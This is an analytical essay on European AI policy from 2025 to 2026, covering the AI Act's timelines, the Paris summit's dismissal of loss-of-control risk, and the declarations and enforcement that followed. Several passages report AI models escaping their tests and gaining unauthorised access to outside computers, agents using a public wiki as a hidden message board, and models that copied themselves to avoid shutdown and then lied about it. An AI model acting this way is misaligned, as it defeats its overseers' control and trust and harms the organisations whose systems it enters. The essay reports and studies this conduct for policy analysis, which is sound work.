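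Some lawmakers and an industry group objected to the final Code. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, a group of lawmakers including Axel Voss, who had cut the survival wording in 2016, thought the Code still narrowed the Act. They complained that most developers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while Parliament was not consulted on significant changes. A technology industry association objected that the Code went beyond the Act and was too prescriptive.

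### Which rules apply, and when

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act and delays parts of it. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and that the delay was meant to allow time for technical standards. The Council adopted it on 29 June (Council of the European Union, *Voting result*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*), six days before the rules on hiring software and other sensitive uses would have begun to apply.

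These are the current dates, mostly from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The dates for older models and for older systems that public authorities use come from Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
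| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; most transparency rules, such as those for chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban, added by the Omnibus, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for sensitive uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
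| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Rules for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Omnibus did not change when the duties for frontier models began. Stieffatre explains in *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* that companies had a year to get used to them, because the Commission could not impose penalties until August 2026. The Commission's enforcement powers therefore began just after the OpenAI incident of July 2026.

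As a result, the EU is applying its rules on catastrophic risk more than two years before its rules on biased hiring software. The high-risk rules depend on technical standards that were not ready, whereas the Code of Practice was finished in 2025 and concerned only a few companies, so the timing doesn't mean that European legislators had come to care more about catastrophe. Because of the delay, the high-risk rules will never apply to a private employer's hiring tool that is on the market before December 2027, unless someone significantly changes its design afterwards.

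## Why was talk of extinction dismissed at the 2025 Paris summit?

The organisers of the Paris summit played down the risk of extinction mainly because they wanted to attract investment to French and European AI. Anne Bouverot, the French official in charge, also saw no evidence that people might lose control of AI. But the organisers did not focus on fundamental rights instead. The closing statement mentions human rights only in general terms and leaves out discrimination and privacy, which are central to the EU's AI law. The summit is therefore better evidence of European industrial policy than of a preference for protecting rights over preventing catastrophe.

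### From "safety" to "action"

At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 governments signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (Tech Brew, 2025). France was one of them. The South Korean hosts of the next summit dropped "safety" from its name and gave innovation and inclusion the same weight as safety. France then called its own event the AI Action Summit.

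Bouverot was President Macron's special envoy for the summit. She had earned a doctorate in AI in the early 1990s, decided that the technology would not affect society any time soon, and made a career in telecommunications instead. In July 2024, she explained the summit's change of name from "Safety" to "Action" on a podcast by the Washington AI Network (2024). She said "Safety" tended to make people concentrate on risks and kept them from being "on the front foot", while "Action" was meant to show that governments were not "just meeting to meet". She wanted no more voluntary commitments from AI companies and preferred technical standards, with companies publishing how well they met them. She also wondered what frontier models and red teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) meant to ordinary citizens, who might care more about using AI to detect cancer or improve schools.

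The summit had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Its agenda did not mention the risk of an AI system escaping human control. When an interviewer asked about this shortly before the summit, Bouverot answered, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She added that Bletchley had taken place during "a bit of a science fiction moment", when ChatGPT was new. Critics shortened this remark, and Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* says she dismissed existential risks themselves as "science fiction". She was describing the mood of 2023, although she plainly thought that fears of losing control were part of it.

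Scientists led by Yoshua Bengio had published the first full International AI Safety Report in January, with the backing of 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. It covered loss of control among other risks. Transformer complains that the organisers presented it at a side event in a back room while company executives featured most prominently. Transformer is partisan, but its complaint has some support, because the summit's closing statement does not mention the report.

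### Two days of investment announcements

Just before the summit opened, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure in France. On the second day, von der Leyen announced that the EU would try to mobilise €200 billion. European companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and the EU would add €50 billion. The total included a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training the most complex models, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025).

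Events in January partly explain the size of the figures. A record from the French Assemblée nationale mentions the figures alongside Stargate, an American plan to spend about $500 billion on data centres over four years, and a cheap but powerful model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

In September 2023, von der Leyen read the statement on extinction aloud to the European Parliament. In Paris, by contrast, von der Leyen (2025) said in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year, and she concluded that Europe had to accelerate. She wanted a way of life "where AI is everywhere". She described the AI Act as a single set of safety rules that replaced 27 national ones, and promised to cut red tape. The Act's first prohibitions, on practices such as social scoring, had taken effect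 nine days earlier, but she did not mention them or fundamental rights.

At the same summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He rejected an "overly precautionary regulatory regime", attacked the EU's privacy and online content laws, and asked Europeans to be more optimistic. Near the end he said that not all concerns about safety would "go out the window".

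The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's speech as a rejection of European precaution. Vance certainly rejected European law, but he was much closer to his hosts on the merits of opportunity and lighter rules than his tone suggested.

### What the closing statement left out

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists 15 organisations and 57 countries as signatories, including China and all 27 EU members. (The list includes Estonia twice, and some news reports gave higher totals.) By 6 February, four days before the summit opened, the EU governments had agreed to endorse the statement, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). So the EU's position did not depend on anything Vance said in Paris.

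The statement's priorities include wider access to AI, innovation, less market concentration, good jobs and sustainability. On safety, it praises the two earlier summits and notes the voluntary commitments companies made there, but does not mention catastrophe or loss of control. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley, called the same omission in a leaked draft "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

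The summit's statement offered little on rights either. The signatories want AI to be "human rights based", and they list human rights and gender equality among the subjects for a "global reflection". But they do not mention bias, and they propose no remedy for people whose rights an AI system violates, such as a woman rejected by biased hiring software. Their concrete projects were a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory for AI's energy use and a network of observatories for its effects on jobs. The summit did therefore address some present concerns, in energy and jobs.

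The preparations for the summit were similar. When the podcast host asked Bouverot how much time she spent worrying about bias, she replied that bias was a problem in the real world too, then turned to the shortage of women in AI and her hope for gender-balanced photographs of the summit. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025) shows that when she appeared before the lower house's foreign affairs committee on 5 February 2025, Sabrina Sebaihi, a Green member, raised wrongful arrests after facial recognition and software that favours men's CVs, and asked whether governments would act together. Bouverot did not answer, but Julien Nocetti, an adviser at the foreign ministry, said briefly that the summit would discuss discriminatory bias and that the EU took it very seriously.

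The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement, apparently for different reasons. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Officially, at least, its complaint was that the text was too weak. According to *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025), the American delegation objected to references to existential risk, the environment and a role for the UN. The published text does not mention existential risk, so if the Americans did object to such a reference, it must have been in another draft or in the discussions.

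### How far industrial interest explains the summit

Bouverot told the committee that the summit had a "clear" economic objective, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. She described a third way between the Americans and the Chinese, based on smaller open-source models built for specific uses. France already had Mistral AI, which might lead the way, and she thought DeepSeek's success showed that open source gave newcomers a cheaper route into the market.

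Rules against catastrophic risk are awkward for this strategy. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can add a safeguard or switch the model off if it discovers that the model helps people make pathogens. A company that has published an open model cannot do this, because other people have copies. A duty to restrict or withdraw dangerous models is therefore harder for a developer like Mistral to meet than for one like OpenAI. Small models that help factories schedule repairs do not raise this problem.

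AI companies also helped shape the advice the government received. Bouverot had co-chaired a commission on AI that reported to Macron in March 2024. *AI impact, futures stakes, and governance* (Varoquaux, 2024), a presentation by one of its members, lists eight technology executives, four academics and three people from civil society on the commission. They included Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive; Yann LeCun of Meta; and Cédric O, a former digital minister who had helped found Mistral. Industry influence may also help explain why France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on foundation models in a November 2023 paper.

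On the second day of the summit, the European Commission adopted a work programme that listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. It had proposed the directive in 2022 to help people sue when AI harmed them, for example through discriminatory hiring software. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to the harmful output. The Commission said it was withdrawing the directive because it foresaw no agreement on the text, so industry lobbying may not have been decisive. But the decision, which had little to do with extinction, reduced the protection of rights in the same week that von der Leyen promised less red tape.

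Industrial interest is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Mistral was founded in 2023, five years after the EU's expert group had based its work on fundamental rights, so the company cannot have caused the EU's original focus. It is also unclear which policy would have served French industry best. Most frontier companies in early 2025 were American, and strict rules for only the most capable models would have burdened them first. A government that expected its own companies to stay behind might have welcomed such rules. France opposed them because it hoped that Mistral would catch up, so its opposition depended on a prediction as well as on industrial interest.

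Britain also fits the explanation poorly. It was proud of Google DeepMind in London, yet it hosted the summit that put catastrophic risk on the international agenda. In November 2026, France signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which mentions loss of control, even though it still had Mistral to promote.

The summit also had a diplomatic purpose. Seven months beforehand, Pouget (2024) observed in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that many governments were more afraid of missing out on AI than of being destroyed by it. Bouverot said she heard demands for computing power, data and training wherever she went. A summit about these needs was more likely to please India, which co-hosted it, and the African and Latin American countries that attended.

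Industrial interest explains the summit's agenda and announcements very well, and the organiser took the unusual step of confirming that motive in public. It explains less well why she and her colleagues found loss of control implausible. They had arguments for that view and may have held it sincerely, even though it was convenient.

### "There is no evidence"

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission concluded in its 2024 report that people should be vigilant about AI but not afraid of it. It said that no AI could yet surpass human intelligence in all tasks, "let alone" threaten humanity's existence. Such prospects might never materialise, it argued, and could not be "the alpha and omega" of policy. Citing a study by the American research organisation RAND, the Commission also doubted that generative AI made biological or chemical weapons any easier to produce than an online search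 did. It compared the fear of AI with an old fear that the speed of trains would blind passengers.

In February 2025 Bouverot could still correctly say that no AI system had escaped its developers and caused a disaster, but researchers had already published evidence relevant to that danger. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models, reported that some models, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude, tried to copy themselves to another server in a fictional scenario where they faced shutdown. When the researchers asked why, the models sometimes lied. In the same month Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research reported that Claude had strategically misled its developers during training.

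Researchers had designed these artificial tests to find out whether such behaviour was possible, and no model escaped. The results made loss of control more plausible but did not show that it was likely in ordinary use, and they showed even less about extinction.

The disagreement was partly about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Bouverot wanted to work "from the level of scientific consensus", whatever that level was. Bengio argued that loss of control could be so severe that governments should apply the precautionary principle without waiting for consensus. European doctrine supports Bengio on this point because it requires neither consensus nor conclusive proof. It does require more than conjecture, so it would more readily justify testing frontier models for behaviours that could lead to loss of control than halting AI development.

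*Big bang, low bar*, an article on public discussion of risk, defends a similar principle: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a reason to investigate the risk, as the French commission recommended. It wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to anticipate new dangers, and France had launched an AI evaluation institute by the time of the summit. The commission's advice was thus more cautious than the phrase "science fiction" suggests.

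### "It distracts from present harm"

Ministers have limited time, and discussing superintelligence leaves less of it for problems such as biased welfare software. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, made the same point in London on the opening day of the Bletchley summit. If an old man loses his health care plan because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

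MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, is sceptical about extinction but takes some catastrophic risks seriously. He thinks talk of extinction distracts people from risks he considers real and urgent, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. He wants government institutes to test frontier models for these risks and for bias. Britain had just renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and he approved because the new name fitted that work better. The Paris statement fell short of his standard because it mentions none of these dangers except risks to "information integrity".

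Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 different people. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

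Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

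If fear of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about extinction should become less worried about those harms, and the numbers in the last three rows of this table should be negative. Each figure is the change in the average rating compared with the control group, and an asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

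| Rating after reading about existential risk | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a great impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk but did not consistently reduce their worry about immediate harms. The exception was a drop of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (*p* = 0.051). Reading about existential risk may make problems such as biased software seem less important, but the drop did not recur in the larger third study, whose result makes a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. In every group of that study, participants thought AI was more likely to cause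 immediate harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence against a simple form of the distraction argument, which assumes that people have a fixed capacity for worry, but weaker evidence about governments. Participants read a few headlines once, and none of the samples came from the EU. Unlike officials, participants did not have to divide a budget or fill an agenda. When the EU's Code of Practice put catastrophic risks first, it made the assessment of many risks to rights less strict, so institutions can trade one concern against the other even if the public does not.

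Paris provides a test of the opposite policy. The organisers removed extinction from the agenda, and discrimination did not take its place. Investment did.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give campaigners another reason to talk less about extinction. They argue that messages about it have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger with their own lives. Concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They may well be right about communication, but this does not show that the warnings are false.

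### "It serves the American giants"

Safety rules can protect large companies from competition. Suppose testing and documenting a new model costs €5 million. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in €10 billion, but 10 per cent for a start-up that takes in €50 million. If fear of extinction leads governments to adopt such rules, the biggest companies may benefit, whether or not they invented the fear.

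Pouget explains that the French commission objected to an American order requiring providers of computing power to report foreigners who trained powerful models. Its members thought this would slow foreign competitors, make economic espionage easier and strengthen American domination. Pouget notes that the United States had also imposed reporting requirements on its own AI companies, but this did not impress the commission. President Trump had repealed the order on foreigners by the time of the summit.

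Vance used much the same argument while promising to keep American AI on top. He said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, people should ask whom the rules would benefit (Kowatek, *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*). That sensible question also applies to companies that oppose rules. Mistral had as much to gain from weak rules on powerful models as its American rivals might have had from strict ones.

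In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a Californian bill that would have made the largest developers guard against catastrophic harm. Their opposition does not fit neatly with the argument that large companies see such laws mainly as a barrier against competitors, since they should then have supported the bill. They may still want rules that are light enough for them but too heavy for a start-up. But that motive would not explain why Bengio and Russell, who are academics, supported the bill.

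Legislators can also write laws that spare most small companies. The AI Act's duties on systemic risk start at a very high level of training computation, so most start-ups never face them. The French complaint remains fair for a European company that reaches the frontier with far less money than its rivals. Governments could help such a company by funding testing. Who profits from the rules does not determine whether frontier models are dangerous.

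### Europeans who rejected the summit's line

Not all Europeans agreed with Macron and von der Leyen. Torchio, at the European Policy Centre in Brussels, welcomed the investment and Macron's broader agenda but thought the summit had failed on safety. She wanted Europe to pursue growth and safety together, keep working through the summits and enforce its digital laws despite American pressure. She also opposed withdrawing the AI Liability Directive, which was mainly for people whom AI had already harmed. Her position therefore combined concerns about safety and existing harm, both of which the summit had neglected.

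MacCarthy quotes Max Tegmark, the Swedish head of the Future of Life Institute, as complaining that the work begun at Bletchley had been "guillotined" in Paris. Demis Hassabis, the British head of Google DeepMind, warned the same week that AI with general human abilities might be only five years away. He wanted economists, philosophers and social scientists to spend more time on what such a world should be like.

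The French public was also more cautious than its government. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission cited a 2023 survey in which 68 per cent of French people thought AI development should be paused, compared with 74 per cent of people in the United States and 79 per cent in China. The result is hard to read as a demand for faster development, though it does not measure belief in extinction risk, since people may have wanted a pause to protect their jobs or privacy.

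European law also addressed risks that the organisers were unwilling to discuss. While Bouverot was telling interviewers that there was no evidence of loss of control, experts appointed by the European Commission were drafting the Code of Practice, under which developers would be asked to test for it. The AI Act's duties on systemic risk were due to apply to new models from that August in every member state, including France.

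## What did European leaders do when AI systems escaped their tests in 2026?

European leaders responded to the incidents of 2026 with warnings, two international declarations and a first round of enforcement. The declarations called for control of frontier models and did not mention discrimination or privacy. The incidents best explain this change in focus, since EU officials were already treating loss of control as a serious risk before the heads of American labs called for a slowdown. The labs' warnings influenced what some leaders said in September, including their wording. A wish to stand apart from Washington was probably the least important cause.

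During tests in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gained access to the computers of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The companies began disclosing these incidents in July, and new cases were still emerging in September.

### From the August warnings to "pace the frontier"

On 25 August Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU saw losing control of AI as one of the most serious security risks. "I wouldn't say I'm afraid of it," she added, according to The Express Tribune's *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (2026). She pointed out that the AI Act already required developers to keep assessing such risks.

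Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was blunter on 11 September, saying it was high time for the companies to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

The next day Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay whose phrase "pace the frontier" became the autumn's slogan. He asked rival labs to improve their models more slowly and to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. He also wanted an antitrust exemption from the US government, because competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that competition already gave labs a reason to build safely,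 according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*.

On 16 September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen used her most important speech of the year, the State of the Union address to the European Parliament, to warn of hacking on a scale nobody had thought possible and of models that improve themselves. She said the heads of the most advanced companies were calling for a slowdown on such models, and added, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too" (quoted in Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*). In 2019, the Commission's expert group had mentioned self-improving AI only in a footnote.

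Her proposal for frontier models, which the AI Act already covered, was mild. She wanted to bring the main labs together to discuss how Europe could support the industry's own efforts, and she gave no date. She was much stricter about social media in the same speech. The European Commission summarised her plan for a law on children's use of online services as a reversal of the burden of proof, under which platforms would have to prove that they were safe for children.

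### "I am the Hoax Buster"

President Trump had dismissed the subject two days before her speech. In six posts on 14 September he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea of robots marching into cities. He said the only safeguard AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the United States must not lose a race with China. He also accused Amodei of pretending to be an angel, as RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports.

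Trump repeated the argument at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI, and described AI's critics as the same people who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within twelve years. Global warming is real, so the comparison, if valid, undermines his argument. But he also said that "we have to be careful" with AI, which fits awkwardly with the rest of his remarks (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*).

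Trump rejected general rules and international supervision, which would have limited his own discretion as well as the companies', but he did not object to every form of control. He boasted that his administration already had enormous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and it had used some of it. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration had held up the release of the company's Mythos model.

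The day after his speech, Altman and Amodei were due to brief the UN Security Council on AI and international security, along with Yoshua Bengio and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. France had organised the session, whose stated subjects were malicious use and the risk of losing control of advanced models. In February 2025 Anne Bouverot, the French summit envoy, had seen no evidence of a loss-of-control risk.

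The disagreement had once been between worried Americans and relaxed Europeans, but by late September it divided Americans. The American president and the heads of several labs in the US were giving the world opposite advice. Most European leaders who spoke up agreed with the lab heads, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia sided with the president.

### The Call for Control

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models came out on 21 September, the day before Trump's UN speech. Its signatories first acknowledged AI's potential and warned that the rapid development of frontier models posed serious risks. They wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around the safeguards in their tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and that leading scientists and executives were warning about the pace of development. They then made three requests:

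1. Companies should develop safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents.
3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

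The first request is oddly addressed, since a company cannot make testing mandatory for its competitors and the signatories did not name an authority that would. The third request could matter most, but the signatories only asked states to explore it.

Finland's president published a list of 22 names, with Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and Alexander Stubb of Finland at the top. It also includes von der Leyen, German chancellor Friedrich Merz, and leaders or foreign ministers from Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Only eight of the EU's 27 members appear: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. France, Italy, the United Kingdom, the United States and China were not among the first signatories.

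France's absence did not mean it opposed the Call, because the declaration France sponsored in November listed the Call among the work it built on.

### The Paris Declaration

President Macron's government gathered officials and companies in Paris on 9 November, in the city where talk of safety had been so unwelcome 21 months earlier. The result has two names. It is the Paris Declaration in the Dutch government's version and a "call" in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but the text is the same. Government.nl lists the signatories:

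| | Signed | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | United States, China, Germany, the European Commission |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | Google, Meta, Elon Musk's AI company |

Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both backed Amodei's call in September, but neither man's company signed. Germany and the Commission did not sign either, though both had signed the Call for Control seven weeks before.

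The governments and companies promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and on risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control". They would publish non-sensitive findings from their evaluations and share information about serious incidents. Governments would provide confidential channels for whistleblowers. Both groups also recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage. The Commission had decided in February 2025 to withdraw its own proposal on that subject.

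One promise goes further than the AI Act. Developers committed to mechanisms for shutting models down "including during training and internal use", whereas the Act mostly leaves out models that are not yet on the market. The incidents happened at that earlier stage. But the promise covers only operations within the developer's control. In the worst kind of escape, a model would copy itself onto computers its developer does not own, and the developer could not shut it down there.

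Mistral and the other developers also signed a passage acknowledging the risk that users will strip the safeguards out of a model, while insisting on the benefits of models that anyone can download. French policy in 2025 had focused mostly on the benefits.

### What the Commission's advisers recommended

EU leaders discussed AI again in Dublin in mid-November. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) describes two goals, strengthening Europe's AI industry and dealing with the risks. On 16 November, two bodies that advise the Commission, the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and the European Group on Ethics, published a joint statement. Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* summarises their view that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice".

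The advisers thought low-risk uses of AI could spread faster, but that highly autonomous systems and decisions that are hard to reverse needed stronger testing and human oversight. They did not ask for a general pause. They wanted Europe to be able to evaluate models without depending on the companies that make them. They also warned against weakening existing law and named fundamental rights among the things that regulation must always protect. Of the autumn's main European texts, theirs came closest to treating rights and loss of control as parts of one problem.

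### How the AI Office used its powers

The Commission had been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August. Cornelißen sets out what it can do:

- demand documents and information from a developer;
- evaluate a model and require access to it;
- order a developer to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- impose fines, including for misleading answers or for refusing access.

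Between its first letter to a company and an order such as a recall, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

The AI Office sent its first letters on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". More than 30 companies received a request, and most of the letters went to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the Office. Some of the questions concerned copyright and transparency rather than safety. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received a request.

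By October, the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to both companies, if a Euronews report is right (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The companies had voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the Office judged these insufficient. Virkkunen told the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models, without naming them. Among other things, the Office wanted to know whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

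OpenAI had also filed an incident report about agents that used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had the report but would not say when it arrived. The date matters because the Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the wiki weeks before the company publicly confirmed the story. Meanwhile, the EU's cybersecurity agency had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

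This enforcement is real but at an early stage. The Office's evaluation unit began with 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice had wanted 100 in the Office's safety unit.

### Does the Act reach a failed test?

*Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that in October Virkkunen called the AI Act perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents. Lawyers are less sure. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) says the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic raises the question of whether the Act applies at all to models that escape from testing.

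The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a company whose unreleased prototype broke into someone else's computers can argue that the Act doesn't cover the incident.

The Commission could answer that developers of the most capable models must reduce systemic risks that come from developing them, as well as from selling them. That argument is fairly strong if the company was running further tests on a model already on sale, but weaker if the model was a prototype. The Commission could also point out that, under the Act, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines this as testing that a developer carries out outside the laboratory to gather data, and an escape the developer did not intend hardly fits that definition.

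Virkkunen's claim is therefore well supported for models that Europeans can buy. For prototypes, it will remain doubtful until the Commission decides and a court reviews the decision, or until legislators change the law. Such a change would not be hard to justify, since virus laboratories have to follow safety rules even if they sell nothing.

### Copied language, weaker rules and promises without force

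Cori Crider, who heads the Future of Tech Institute, told Soares and Jahangir that she was not thrilled to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale" in von der Leyen's speech. She is right that von der Leyen copied his wording, which was four days old. Von der Leyen also offered to support a plan that the industry had designed for itself. A regulator that adopts a company's description of a problem may also adopt the company's preferred solution, in this case voluntary coordination between competitors.

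Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails while the Commission was working with the technology industry to deregulate. In the same speech, *State of the Union 2026 Address* (von der Leyen, 2026), she claimed that twelve simplification packages were saving businesses around €17 billion a year in administrative costs. One of these packages delayed the rules on hiring software but not those on frontier models, so Vranken's criticism is stronger on rights than on catastrophic risk. The autumn's declarations did not help a woman rejected by biased hiring software in 2026, and the delay postponed her protection by a year or more.

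Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed von der Leyen's directness but said that clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems were still missing. He also asked what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under meaningful human control. This is the strongest of the criticisms, because the Commission can withdraw such a model but has never published a rule for when it would.

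The Paris Declaration has similar weaknesses. It sets no deadlines or penalties, and developers promised to support independent evaluation of their models only "where appropriate" and in line with existing practice. In 2024 Bouverot had wanted no more voluntary commitments from AI companies, but two years later her government collected new ones. Still, a company that publicly promises to keep a working off switch during training will find it harder to explain an escape, and whistleblowers can hold it to that promise. But the declaration cannot force a company to act, and several of the biggest companies stayed away.

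### Evidence, imitation or independence?

EU law lets authorities act on incomplete evidence but not on conjecture. Until 2026, the evidence for loss of control came mostly from artificial tests in which researchers had tried to provoke it. After that summer, officials also had victims to interview and incident reports to read. The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026) reports that in October a co-founder of Google DeepMind called the incidents "early warning shots".

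The dates support this explanation. Virkkunen gave her warning more than two weeks before Amodei's essay, and Regnier threatened a recall the day before the essay. The AI Office's letters of 24 August are weaker evidence, since it would probably have sent some as soon as its powers began. France's change of position also fits, because its government had said in 2025 that it lacked evidence and acted once there was some. Leaders mainly asked for testing, evaluation and incident reports, as one would expect from officials who thought a danger was real but poorly understood.

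However, European legislators had already written loss of control into the AI Act's recitals in 2024, with much less evidence, so the incidents cannot explain that decision. They do explain why heads of government began to talk about the risk and why the AI Office had specific questions to ask. The incidents also provide little evidence about extinction, which neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration mentions.

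The case for imitation rests mainly on von der Leyen. She cited the opinion of chief executives as her reason, as she had in 2023 when she read out the statement on extinction that several of them had signed. The Commission's own guidance on precaution asks for a scientific evaluation, and a chief executive's opinion is not one. Their opinion is still some evidence, because they see new models before anyone else and most companies do not ask to be slowed down. But she had to choose which chief executives to believe, since Zuckerberg and Huang also run large technology companies. And the AI Office did not defer to the labs when it rejected their documents as insufficient.

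These two explanations are hard to separate completely because officials got much of their evidence from the labs, which disclosed several of the incidents and then told officials what they meant. That is a good argument for the independent evaluators the Commission's advisers want.

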